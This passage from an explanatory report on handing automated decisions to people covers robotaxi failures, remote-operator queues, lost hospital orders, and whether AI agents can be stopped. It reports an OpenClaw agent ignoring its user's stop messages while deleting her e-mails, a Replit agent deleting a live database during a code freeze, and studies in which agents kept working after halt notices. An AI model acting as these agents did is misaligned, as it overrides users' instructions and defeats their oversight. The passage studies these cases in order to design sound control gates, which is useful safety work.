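- **5.8 seconds:** Wheel slip triggered a gradual stop.
- **8.8 seconds:** The car stopped for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The Cruise car had reached a much safer state at 1.78 seconds, but left it because its software was designed to look for a better one. Without the wheel slip, the car could have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the collision detector chose between pulling over and staying put by the type, place and severity of the impact. It treated "side impact" as a fact. The software had lost track of the pedestrian directly in front of the car a moment earlier, but the choice of manoeuvre did not take her unknown position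 into account.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and updated the detector so that a car would stay still in the same situation. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could otherwise recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Koopman proposes more generally that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist, including any underneath it. He considers a brief wait for remote staff worth the disruption, and suspects that public anger about robotaxis blocking streets had pushed the design toward moving the car.

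The cost comparison supports Koopman's position. Suppose that blocking a lane for a few minutes costs $500 and the harm of dragging a person is valued at $5 million. Moving off is then justified only if the chance that someone is under the car is below about 1 in 10,000. That chance is surely higher after the car has hit something it treats as a person.

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis in Wuhan, China, had the opposite problem. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more, GDN Online reported. The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lane of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

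The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. Gioino (2026) reports that people were stuck for up to two hours, some of them on elevated roads. Police recorded no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles hitting stopped cars from behind. China then suspended new licences for autonomous cars, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

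The police named only a suspected system failure as the cause, so it isn't clear whether the cars stopped by design. Either way, they were not in a safe state where they stopped, and the number of cars made it worse. Other drivers can get round one stationary car and a technician can fetch it, but a hundred block roads across a city and leave too few people to help. A car that can lose its connection or its main computer should have a second, simpler system on board that can still bring it to the roadside, after checking that nobody is in the way.

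Waiting for remote staff, as Koopman recommends after a collision, also works best when few cars need help at once. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo, another robotaxi company, with a backlog of cars waiting for a person's confirmation.

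## What happens when unknown cases are handed to people?

When a gate holds an action until a person decides, the delay depends on how many other cases are waiting for the same people. A company can easily overlook this while its system is small, because a few cases a day never form a queue.

### A queue with limited capacity

Suppose 40 remote agents answer questions from a fleet of robotaxis, spending 30 seconds on each. (The figures are invented.) Together they can answer 80 questions a minute. On an ordinary day 60 arrive each minute, and cars rarely wait long. Then something unusual happens across the whole city, and 120 arrive each minute. The queue grows by 40 a minute, so after 15 minutes 600 questions are waiting. If the agents answer the oldest first, the newest will wait seven and a half minutes.

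In general, if a requests arrive each minute and the agents can clear only c of them, then after t minutes

requests waiting = (a − c)t, and wait for the newest request = (a − c)t / c.

The delays continue for another half hour after the surge ends. Once arrivals fall back to 60 a minute, the agents can clear only 20 cases a minute from the backlog.

A deadline limits the wait but doesn't let agents answer more requests. If each car stops waiting after two minutes and follows a default, the agents can answer at most 80 of every 120 requests, so at least a third of the cars will follow the default. When agents take the oldest request first, most of the cars that get an answer wait nearly two minutes for it. When they take the newest first, most of those cars get a quick answer. It is probably best to start with the cars whose waiting does the most harm, such as one outside a fire station,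 but the software has to be able to identify them.

To keep up with 120 requests a minute, the operator would need 60 agents, or would need its agents to answer each request in 20 seconds instead of 30, which makes mistakes more likely. It could also design the cars to send fewer requests.

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff assist self-driving vehicles. The trucking company Aurora replied that a truck whose request gets no response will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Zoox, a robotaxi company, replied that it monitors how busy its staff are and will make fewer cars available if necessary, which reduces the number of requests.

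Waymo replied that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, or over 40 cars per agent. It said that answers took "a matter of seconds" on average and that the cars resolved most of their requests before an agent replied. That staffing may be enough for an average day, but an average is little guide to what happens when hundreds of cars send the same request at once.

### The blackout in San Francisco

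On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some first sent a request for a human agent to confirm that they could go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days. During the blackout, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

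A Waymo manager told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that the cars coped fairly well at first and that the overload built up towards the evening. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and that the company's data show 1,593 stoppages. Each stoppage lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of the hearing, but that figure is probably the number of stoppages rather than cars.

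People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff who tried to report such problems had to wait in a second queue. They called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. But the software seems partly at fault, because it generated the requests the staff couldn't handle. A confirmation request that adds a little safety when one traffic light fails can reduce safety when hundreds fail, because each car waiting for an answer obstructs the others.

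The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that the order of the queue had made things worse. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* argues that ranking and assigning requests poorly can cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering a car that is stuck behind another waiting car achieves nothing until somebody frees the car in front, and a queue that treats every car separately can't account for this.

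Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also told the city that it had trained its hotline staff further and set up a form of triage for operational problems. The first change addresses the cause of this backlog, probably effectively, but it won't help if the next surge comes from a flood or an earthquake, when the number of agents will again be the limit. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many cars it has per remote agent or when it would have more capacity.

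In July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked California for tougher rules after Waymo cars were part of a traffic jam during the Fourth of July celebrations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The jam may have had causes other than unanswered requests.

### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer can do more harm than a late one. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. The US agency that investigates transport accidents gives the sequence of events in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

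1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus.
5. An agent in Michigan answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

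Nobody was hurt. The car was correctly holding until it received the answer, so handing the case to a person caused the wrong release.

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the resulting report from his office, points out that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is easier to believe when the car can check the advice with its sensors. If an agent suggests a path that leads into a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. When a car asks a factual question because its software is unsure of the answer, it has much less to check the reply against.

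Markey's office also suggests that a slow connection may have given the agent an outdated picture. This is unlikely to be the explanation, because Waymo's median delay for its US centres is about 150 milliseconds each way and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car drove off.

The car could still have given some weight to its own evidence. In an invented example, the software puts the probability of a school bus with active signals at 90%, and agents answer this question correctly 98% of the time. Out of 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. They rightly answer "No" in 98 of the other 100. So even with agents this accurate, 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16%, are wrong. Since waiting a little longer for a bus does almost no harm, the car should stay where it is and ask a second agent. If that agent also answers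 "No", the chance of an error falls to about 1 in 270, provided the two agents err independently. They may not, for example if a poor camera image misled them both.

A wrong "Yes" would merely have kept the car waiting, so only the answer that releases the car needs this extra check.

Earlier incidents with Waymo cars and school buses had a different cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes them to an August 2025 software release. Cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes set off again because the software classified them as blocking it. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, two months before the agent's mistake.

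The NTSB's March 2026 account is preliminary and does not yet give a probable cause. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the software update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents, so it may establish how many others involved a remote agent. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March.

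### How often people approve what they should refuse

Trained agents probably make fewer mistakes than members of the public, but outsiders can't tell how many they make. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its remote staff step in, and without that number outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the few known mistakes. Waymo treats its logs of individual incidents as confidential.

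In other settings, people have often failed to catch errors. In Yan's experiment with a simulated AI agent, people who had set standing rules gave personal approval to about 54% of the actions they had not requested. They might have taken more care with real money, but Michigan's professional investigators also did poorly, and the state later reversed 44% of their fraud findings. The two tasks have little in common, and neither rate would apply to a payment desk or a robotaxi company, but a designer who assumes that a person will catch nearly every error needs evidence for that assumption.

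Waymo judges its agents by correctness and handling time, and an agent who makes a mistake has to retrain before returning to work. These measures are sensible if the company counts wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections separately. Otherwise they can reward agents for approving cases without checking them. If 2% of cases are dangerous, an agent who approves everything within a second will be right 98% of the time and will also score well on handling time.

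The share of dangerous cases that people approve matters most, but it is hard to measure. A thousand reviews would contain only about 20 dangerous cases, so an agent who misses 5% of them would approve one and an agent who misses 15% would approve three. Chance could easily produce that difference. A company can learn more by adding test cases with known answers to the queue, though these also take up agents' time.

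### Orders that nobody could see

In October 2020, a hospital in Spokane, Washington, became the first in the US veterans' health service to use a new electronic record system, made by Oracle Cerner. Doctors used it to order scans, laboratory tests and appointments. Unlike the questions in San Francisco and Austin, thousands of these orders never reached the people who were supposed to handle them. *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), an investigation by the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, explains how they disappeared.

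A doctor placing an order had to pick a location from a list, which included locations that the software couldn't match to that type of order. If the doctor picked one of these, the software accepted the order, indicated that it had gone through, and moved it to an "unknown queue" that the hospital's staff didn't know about. By June 2021, more than 11,000 orders had gone to the queue, including 8,531 for radiology.

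The hospital found out because patients asked why nobody had scheduled their scans. A radiology technician reported the missing orders four days after the launch, and the next day Oracle Cerner's support staff found over 2,000 of them. The hospital couldn't open the queue itself, so an Oracle Cerner employee sent a daily list, and hospital staff cancelled and re-entered each order by hand. They couldn't produce the list themselves until March 2022.

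In June 2021 the health service began a clinical review to find out whether the delays had harmed anyone. Clinicians went through 1,286 orders, which took over 400 hours, and physicians spent almost 56 more hours on a second look at some of them. They identified 149 harm events and graded them on the health service's usual scale:

| Harm | Definition | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Permanently reduced bodily function or disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care | 2 |
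| Moderate | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care | 52 |
| Minor | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care | 95 |

One of the two major cases concerned a homeless man at risk of suicide. His psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up appointment for four weeks later, but nobody scheduled it. Two weeks after the missed date, he called a crisis line with a plan to harm himself, and a hospital admitted him.

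Reviewers found harm in about 12% of the orders they examined. That percentage may not hold for all 11,000 orders, because most were for radiology, where staff with a certain level of access could find unprocessed orders in a separate list.

The department's deputy secretary argued that orders go unfulfilled mainly because of human error, such as mistakes in data entry. The inspector general rejected this, and a comparison with the hospital's old record system supports the inspector general. The old system alerted doctors when they entered an invalid order and blocked them from signing it, so the mistake took only a few seconds to fix. In the new system, the same mistake could leave a patient without care for months.

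Oracle Cerner removed the unmatched locations in September 2021 and added a warning for doctors in February 2022, but orders still ended up in the queue. In June 2022 an official told the inspectors that the queue held 28 orders on average, but the inspectors had found 522 that morning. VA OIG made two recommendations. One was to review why Oracle Cerner hadn't told the department about the queue, and VA OIG closed it as not implemented. The other was to evaluate the queue and the measures against it, and VA OIG accepted in February 2023 that the department had done so.

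The record system used a fixed set of matches between orders and locations rather than AI. The orders disappeared because of what happened after the software failed to find a match, and an AI system can fail in the same way. If a fraud model abstains and writes the case to a list marked "human review", the program that sent the case may record it as submitted and move on. If nobody is shown that list, nobody will review the case. A model that handles a million cases and abstains on 1% of them would put 10,000 on the list.

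A simple count can reveal the loss:

cases handed over = cases answered + cases expired + cases still waiting.

If the left side is larger, some cases have gone missing. In Spokane, comparing the orders doctors signed with those departments received would have shown a gap of thousands within the first week, without waiting for patients to complain.

### What a hand-over needs

A shop that authorises a $900 card payment and holds it for review can settle the details before the first case arrives:

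| What the hand-over needs | The shop's arrangement |
|---|---|
| An owner | The employee on duty at the review desk, or her manager if she is away |
| A deadline | Five days, because the hold on the card expires after seven |
| A default at the deadline | Cancel the payment and tell the buyer |
| Evidence for the reviewer | The order, the delivery address, earlier purchases and the reason the model abstained |
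| A check on answers that release the action | A second employee confirms approvals above $500, while one employee is enough for a refusal |

Without an explicit default, the buyer might keep waiting for the camera after the hold lapsed. A robotaxi can rarely stay safely in a traffic lane, so it needs something like Aurora's rule for trucks.

The deadline should apply to answers as well as questions. If an agent says "go ahead" after a wait of seven and a half minutes, the junction may have filled with pedestrians in the meantime. The gate can record when it collected the evidence for each question and reject an answer if that evidence is too old.

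The wording of the question also matters. Waymo's prompt in Austin asked two things at once: whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent could answer "No" because the vehicle looked like a delivery van or because the lights seemed to be off. Two separate questions would have shown which reason applied, and the car could have compared each answer with its own data. Reviewers also need a way to answer "I can't tell". Otherwise they will have to guess, and the gate will treat the guess as a decision.

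Checking approvals adds more work than any other item in the table. Imagine that the shop reviews 1,000 payments of $900, of which 100 are fraudulent, and that an employee wrongly approves 20% of the fraudulent ones. The shop loses $18,000. A second employee with the same error rate would reduce the loss to $3,600 if she judged each case independently, but she may agree by default if she can see that a colleague approved it. She would also have to review about 900 approvals, which nearly doubles the work. If the desk is already busy, the extra reviews will push other payments past their deadline, so the shop has to count these reviews when it decides how many employees it needs.

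## Does stopping an AI agent stop what it is doing?

When a reviewer at a shop checks a payment, the payment waits for her decision. The user of an AI agent may have to stop work that is already under way, while the agent starts a new action every few seconds. The user can send the agent a message, which is an in-band signal and works only if the model complies, or use a stop function in the software that runs the model. With either method, the agent's actions may keep running.

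### Stop messages to an e-mail agent

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can work around the clock for its user. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting e-mails in bulk. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the chat, which shows what she wrote while the agent worked:

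- **6:00 pm:** a question about what was going on
- **6:01 pm:** "Do not do that"
- **6:02 pm:** "Stop don't do anything"
- **6:03 pm:** "STOP OPENCLAW"

The agent went on issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had to kill all the processes on the machine, and by then the agent had deleted or archived hundreds of e-mails.

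Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary. The arrangement had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) presents this explanation as Yue's own account. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered that it did and that it had violated it. This is only weak evidence against her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction.

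Compaction may explain why the deletions began, but not why three messages failed to stop them. OpenClaw compares each chat message with a list of phrases that abort the running task. Before the code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the test for this feature covered six single words, including "stop", "abort" and "exit". None of Yue's messages was just one of those words. If the list had no other entries, OpenClaw would have treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as ordinary conversation, although "stop" alone would have aborted the task.

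According to OpenClaw's release notes (2026), version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Willison's post, added the phrases "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". OpenClaw's current documentation also lists "stop don't do anything". The developers were probably responding to her case.

To stop the agent, a message still has to match a listed phrase, so "please stop deleting my e-mails" may not work. Looser matching could mistake a normal request to an e-mail agent, such as "stop the newsletters from this shop", for a command to stop the agent itself. A stop button avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on wording.

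The lost instruction needs a different remedy. A harness is the program that sends requests to a model and carries out the actions in its output. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) says that after every summary the harness should restore standing rules from their original source and keep the user's own messages word for word, up to a size limit. This keeps the instruction in the model's input, though the model can still fail to follow it. A gate that holds every deletion for the user's confirmation doesn't depend on the conversation.

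A coding agent can also break a rule it has been given. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts such projects. He had declared a code freeze, meaning a ban on changes. By his account, the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only a text instruction, and the agent still had access to the data. Replit then announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if the agent doesn't follow a freeze.

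### Halts in the middle of a task

Two incidents are too few to show how often agents obey a stop message. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured this with agents that logged in to a server to report its disk usage, memory, load and busiest programs, using read-only commands. After its first or second command, an agent received a notice that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no further commands. The notice appeared either at the end of a command's output or as a message in the conversation.

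The agents ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. None of them stopped:

| Where the notice appeared | Agents that stopped | Agents that mentioned the halt | Average number of further commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | about 2.5 |
| In the conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | about 2.5 |

Agents that received the halt notice in the conversation finished the remaining commands, wrote their summary and then mentioned the halt. All 20 agents that received no notice also completed the check, so the notice made no visible difference to the work. These agents simply kept working, whereas models in other experiments have actively resisted a shutdown.

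Whether an agent stops depends heavily on the model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command output, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials, and GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. On a simulated task with six models, agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials, 20 of which were Gemini's.

A similar notice worked better before the task began. When the server's login banner prohibited automated access, four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials. An agent that has just logged in has no unfinished work to give up. Gemini was again an exception. It withdrew at login in 11 of 20 trials, fewer than the 16 in which it stopped during the task.

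GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2025, so these rates may not hold for the models in use at the end of 2026. The simulated task also included the newer Claude Sonnet 5, one of five models that each stopped in at most five of 20 trials. The health check was short, and an agent with only two harmless commands left may have been finishing the task. The same delay would matter more if each command deleted a batch of e-mails.

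An agent that ignores a stop notice in a command's output isn't necessarily at fault either. An attacker could plant the same text to sabotage its work, and the agent can't tell who wrote it. Obeying the notice would therefore conflict with the advice to treat tool output as data rather than instructions. This doesn't excuse an agent that ignores a notice in the conversation.

Munirathinam also tried a stop that didn't depend on the model's response. The program running the agent scanned every tool result for the notice and ended the agent's loop when it found one. This worked in all 120 trials, with no false alarms in 60 runs without a notice. Munirathinam points out that the perfect score follows from the design, because the model never gets another turn. But ending the loop only prevents new actions, and an action that has already started may continue in another part of the software.

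### What a stop function should guarantee

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model's tool calls, pauses for approval, and handles cancellations and timeouts. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether these functions really stop actions. He set four conditions:

| Event | Condition |
|---|---|
| Approval | No action that should wait takes effect between the pause and the decision |
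| Rejection | A rejected action never takes effect |
| Resumption | Each action takes effect at most once |
| Cancellation or timeout | Once the caller has learned of the stop, no further action of that run takes effect |

An action takes effect at its commit point, for example when a mail program hands over an e-mail for delivery. A cancelled tool can therefore keep computing without violating the last condition, as long as nothing reaches the outside world. All four conditions are safety properties, so a run that waits for approval forever satisfies them.

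No framework formally specifies these conditions. Khan derives them from the functions' names and documentation. The manual for LangGraph, one of the frameworks, describes pausing "graph execution" until outside input arrives, which suggests that the whole run pauses. Khan therefore calls a violation a mismatch between what users are led to expect and what the software does, and leaves it to the developers to judge whether it is a bug.

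The main tests, which Khan calls probes, involve no AI model, so nobody can attribute a failure to a badly written prompt or a disobedient agent. Each probe is a small program in which ordinary functions stand in for the agent's tools and write a line to a log at the commit point. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a violation, so each probe has a yes-or-no result. He repeated every probe in at least three computing environments and got the same results.

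None of the six frameworks met all four conditions.

### How a parallel action escapes an approval

Suppose the engineering firm's purchasing agent proposes two actions at once. It wants to pay $900 for a camera, which needs a manager's approval, and to send the supplier the order. The firm expects both to wait for the manager. In five of the six frameworks, this could happen instead:

1. The framework starts both actions in the same step to save time.
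2. The payment reaches its approval request and pauses.
3. The order is on a separate branch of the program, which has no approval request, so the framework sends it.
4. The step ends, and the application shows the manager the request.
5. She rejects it, but the supplier already has the order.

The manager couldn't prevent this by answering faster, because the order goes out before the framework lets anyone answer. In one demonstration with LangGraph, the parallel action was a real web request, which reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the test program delivered the rejection.

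Khan excluded the sixth framework, CrewAI, from this comparison because it has no function for approving an action in advance. It asks for human feedback after a tool has run, so a developer who mistakes that feedback for approval has not blocked the action.

To find out exactly when a parallel action escapes, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request:

| Position of the action | Took effect during the pause |
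|---|---|
| Parallel to the request, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the request, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| After the request, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph completes the current step and then waits. A developer can avoid the leak by placing every consequential action after the approval request. This is harder when a model chooses which tools to call together, because the developer doesn't know the combinations in advance. Running one tool call at a time would also work, but it would be slower.

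### How resuming repeats an action

A long pause creates another problem, because the framework has to store its progress and pick it up again later. LangGraph does this by restarting the interrupted node, a block of the workflow, from its beginning. Suppose a node charges a card and then asks the manager to confirm the delivery address:

1. The node charges $900 to the card.
2. It asks for confirmation, and the run pauses.
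3. The manager confirms the address an hour later.
4. LangGraph runs the node again from the top and charges another $900.
5. The node reaches the question, finds the manager's answer and continues.

When the manager approves, the agent restarts the step and charges the card a second time. Khan saw this in both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, and a developer can avoid the double charge by asking for confirmation before charging the card. Three other frameworks store the results of completed work and didn't repeat it.

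### How an action outlives a cancellation

Some tools block, meaning that they occupy the program until they finish. A framework typically runs such a tool on a worker thread, a separate strand of execution, so that the rest of the program can respond in the meantime. Suppose a payment tool is working on such a thread when the user presses "cancel":

1. The framework stops waiting for the thread.
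2. It tells the user that the run is cancelled.
3. The thread, which has received no order to stop, continues.
4. A few seconds later the payment goes out.

All five Python frameworks behaved this way. Asynchronous tools, which regularly hand control back to the main program, stopped properly in the three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. In JavaScript, even an asynchronous tool kept running. The user sees the same "cancelled" message each time and can't tell which kind of tool was running.

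A timeout can fail in the same way if the framework only stops waiting at the deadline. The frameworks differed more in how they handled timeouts. OpenAI's Agents SDK rejects a time limit for a tool it can't interrupt, so the developer sees an error while building the agent. CrewAI waited for the overdue tool to finish and only then reported the timeout. The report was correct that the tool had run too long, but its action still took effect after the deadline.

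Khan's results for the four failures were:

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Repeated action on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
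| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | Yes, on a worker thread | After the deadline, but before the report |

The "No" entries show that developers can avoid some of these failures without giving up pauses or time limits. The table describes particular versions, and later releases may behave differently.

### A command that finished after its "abort"

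Joshi found the same problem in a harness for desktop use. Four seconds into a 30-second command, the test sent Ctrl-C, the usual key combination for interrupting a program. In all three trials, the harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command ran to its end and had its full effect.

The stop did prevent new requests to the model. After about 30 seconds, the harness exited with status 0, which conventionally means success, so a script that had started the agent would have logged a normal finish. In another test, which Joshi ran once, the harness reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command ran to completion and kept the agent busy for 45 seconds.

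When Joshi killed the harness outright, much as Yue did with OpenClaw, the running command also ended in all three trials. Killing the harness may not always stop every process, since in 15 of 88 runs, processes started by tools were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted.

Joshi built the harness and scored it without a second assessor, and the tests covered only a mode that runs a single task without a chat window, so the results can't be used to estimate a failure rate for other products. They do show that an "aborted" message can be false. Such a message can cause further damage, because a model that reads that a payment was aborted may well pay again.

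After a crash, Joshi's harness sends the model a message that the outcome of the interrupted command is unknown and that the model should check before repeating the command. The same message would suit a cancelled payment, because its state is unknown until somebody has checked with the bank.

### How often models trigger the leak

Khan's probes show what the frameworks allow, but whether an approval leak occurs in practice also depends on which tool calls models propose. He gave several models ten tasks in which they could call one consequential tool and two harmless ones, and counted how often they called the consequential tool together with a harmless one. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o's was 75% on a clean-up task and zero on a transfer task, where Claude's was 34%.

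Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and had each complete 300 runs on the three tasks most likely to produce such combinations. Whenever a model proposed the combination, the test program put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another.

| Model | Runs in which the action took effect during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
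| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 |

Every proposed combination led to a leak. Khan notes that this is close to what the mechanism predicts, so the main uncertainty is how often models propose such combinations. The leaks also depended on how the branches were arranged. If the approval request had been directly before the consequential action, LangGraph would have held the action, as it did in all 363 such cases in the random workflows. The 18% total is therefore a rate for selected tasks in a vulnerable arrangement, and isn't a reliable estimate of how often a company's own agents leak.

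The leak had little chance to occur on more ordinary tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline. Over 431 turns with tool calls, the models usually gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches that contained a consequential call also contained a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two or more consequential calls together in nine of its 52 batches, and Claude never did.

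Khan calls the everyday gap latent because the frameworks permit it but the models' usual behavior mostly keeps it from showing. That behavior can change with the task. When he gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are fairly common. The reference solutions for 45 of the benchmark's 115 shop tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks contain at least two consequential changes.

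Public bug reports offer limited support. Khan found 13 reports by other people of related failures, including work repeated after a pause and a cancelled task that ran to completion. None described an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Users may not notice when this happens, or may blame the tool, but the lack of reports is also consistent with the benchmark result.

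### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework that runs actions in parallel can prevent the approval leak in two ways. It can make every consequential action in a step wait for the decision, which adds delay, or it can check each action with a component that tracks the pause. His fix, SoundGate, takes the second approach and puts that component in a separate program so that it doesn't rely on the framework's scheduling.

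The developer wraps each consequential tool in a few lines of code that ask SoundGate for permission before the tool acts. The request names the run, contains a key that identifies the action, and indicates whether the action needs approval. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
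3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still starts parallel branches, repeats nodes and leaves threads running, but none of them can act until SoundGate releases the action. In the examples above, the second $900 charge would fail at the duplicate check, and the late payment from the cancelled run would fail at the first rule. The order to the supplier would wait for the manager only if the developer had marked it as needing approval. If only the payment had that mark, SoundGate would release the order at once, because it holds individual actions rather than the whole run.

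SoundGate's duplicate check depends on the key. An order number works well because it stays the same when a node restarts. If the framework instead generates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate treats a repeated charge as a new action and releases it. If two different orders share a key within a run, SoundGate wrongly refuses the second.

An action can also fail after SoundGate releases it. If the payment tool crashes just after it receives permission, no money moves, but SoundGate has recorded the release and will refuse another attempt. Somebody then has to find out what happened. For an irreversible payment, this is usually better than paying twice.

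With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. Khan also connected SoundGate to all six frameworks, and it blocked every violation he had found there. In 20 customer-service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about one millisecond to each. That test approved every change automatically, so the delay doesn't include the time a person would take to approve one. If SoundGate is unreachable, the tools have to refuse to make changes.

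All of this works only if every path to an action passes through the gate, a condition called complete mediation. Khan's formal verification of the gate's rules can't ensure this. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it can still act during a pause. Khan therefore also tested an operating-system restriction that lets the agent's tools connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then produces a network error when it tries to act, which alerts the developer to the mistake. Actions that don't use the network, such as changing a shared file, need separate restrictions.

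In Yue's case, a gate that held every deletion for her approval would have kept OpenClaw from deleting e-mail on its own, even after it lost her instruction. But the screenshot shows the agent working through terminal commands. If another command could also reach the mail service, a gate on a single e-mail tool would not have been enough, and the gate would have had to control the connection to the service.

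Khan also tested Temporal, a system for long-running workflows that records each completed action. It didn't repeat actions after a restart, but a parallel action could still take effect during a pause for approval, and some cancelled or overdue actions finished anyway. This behaviour is consistent with Temporal's documentation. A company that moves its agent to such a system would still need a gate for those cases. SoundGate also worked with Temporal.

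A gate can't recall an action after releasing it, and an action with several stages needs a separate decision at each stage. If a manager approves the authorisation of a $900 card payment and later rejects the capture, the shop doesn't collect the money, but the authorisation stands until somebody cancels it or it expires.

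## Why does a cancelled or changed decision fail to reach those who act on it?

Software can block an action it has not yet released, but once an alert has gone out to people, whoever cancels it has to reach everyone who received it and everyone they told. On 20 October 2025, safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, cancelled a false alert about a gun at Kenwood High School within two minutes. Police arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps.

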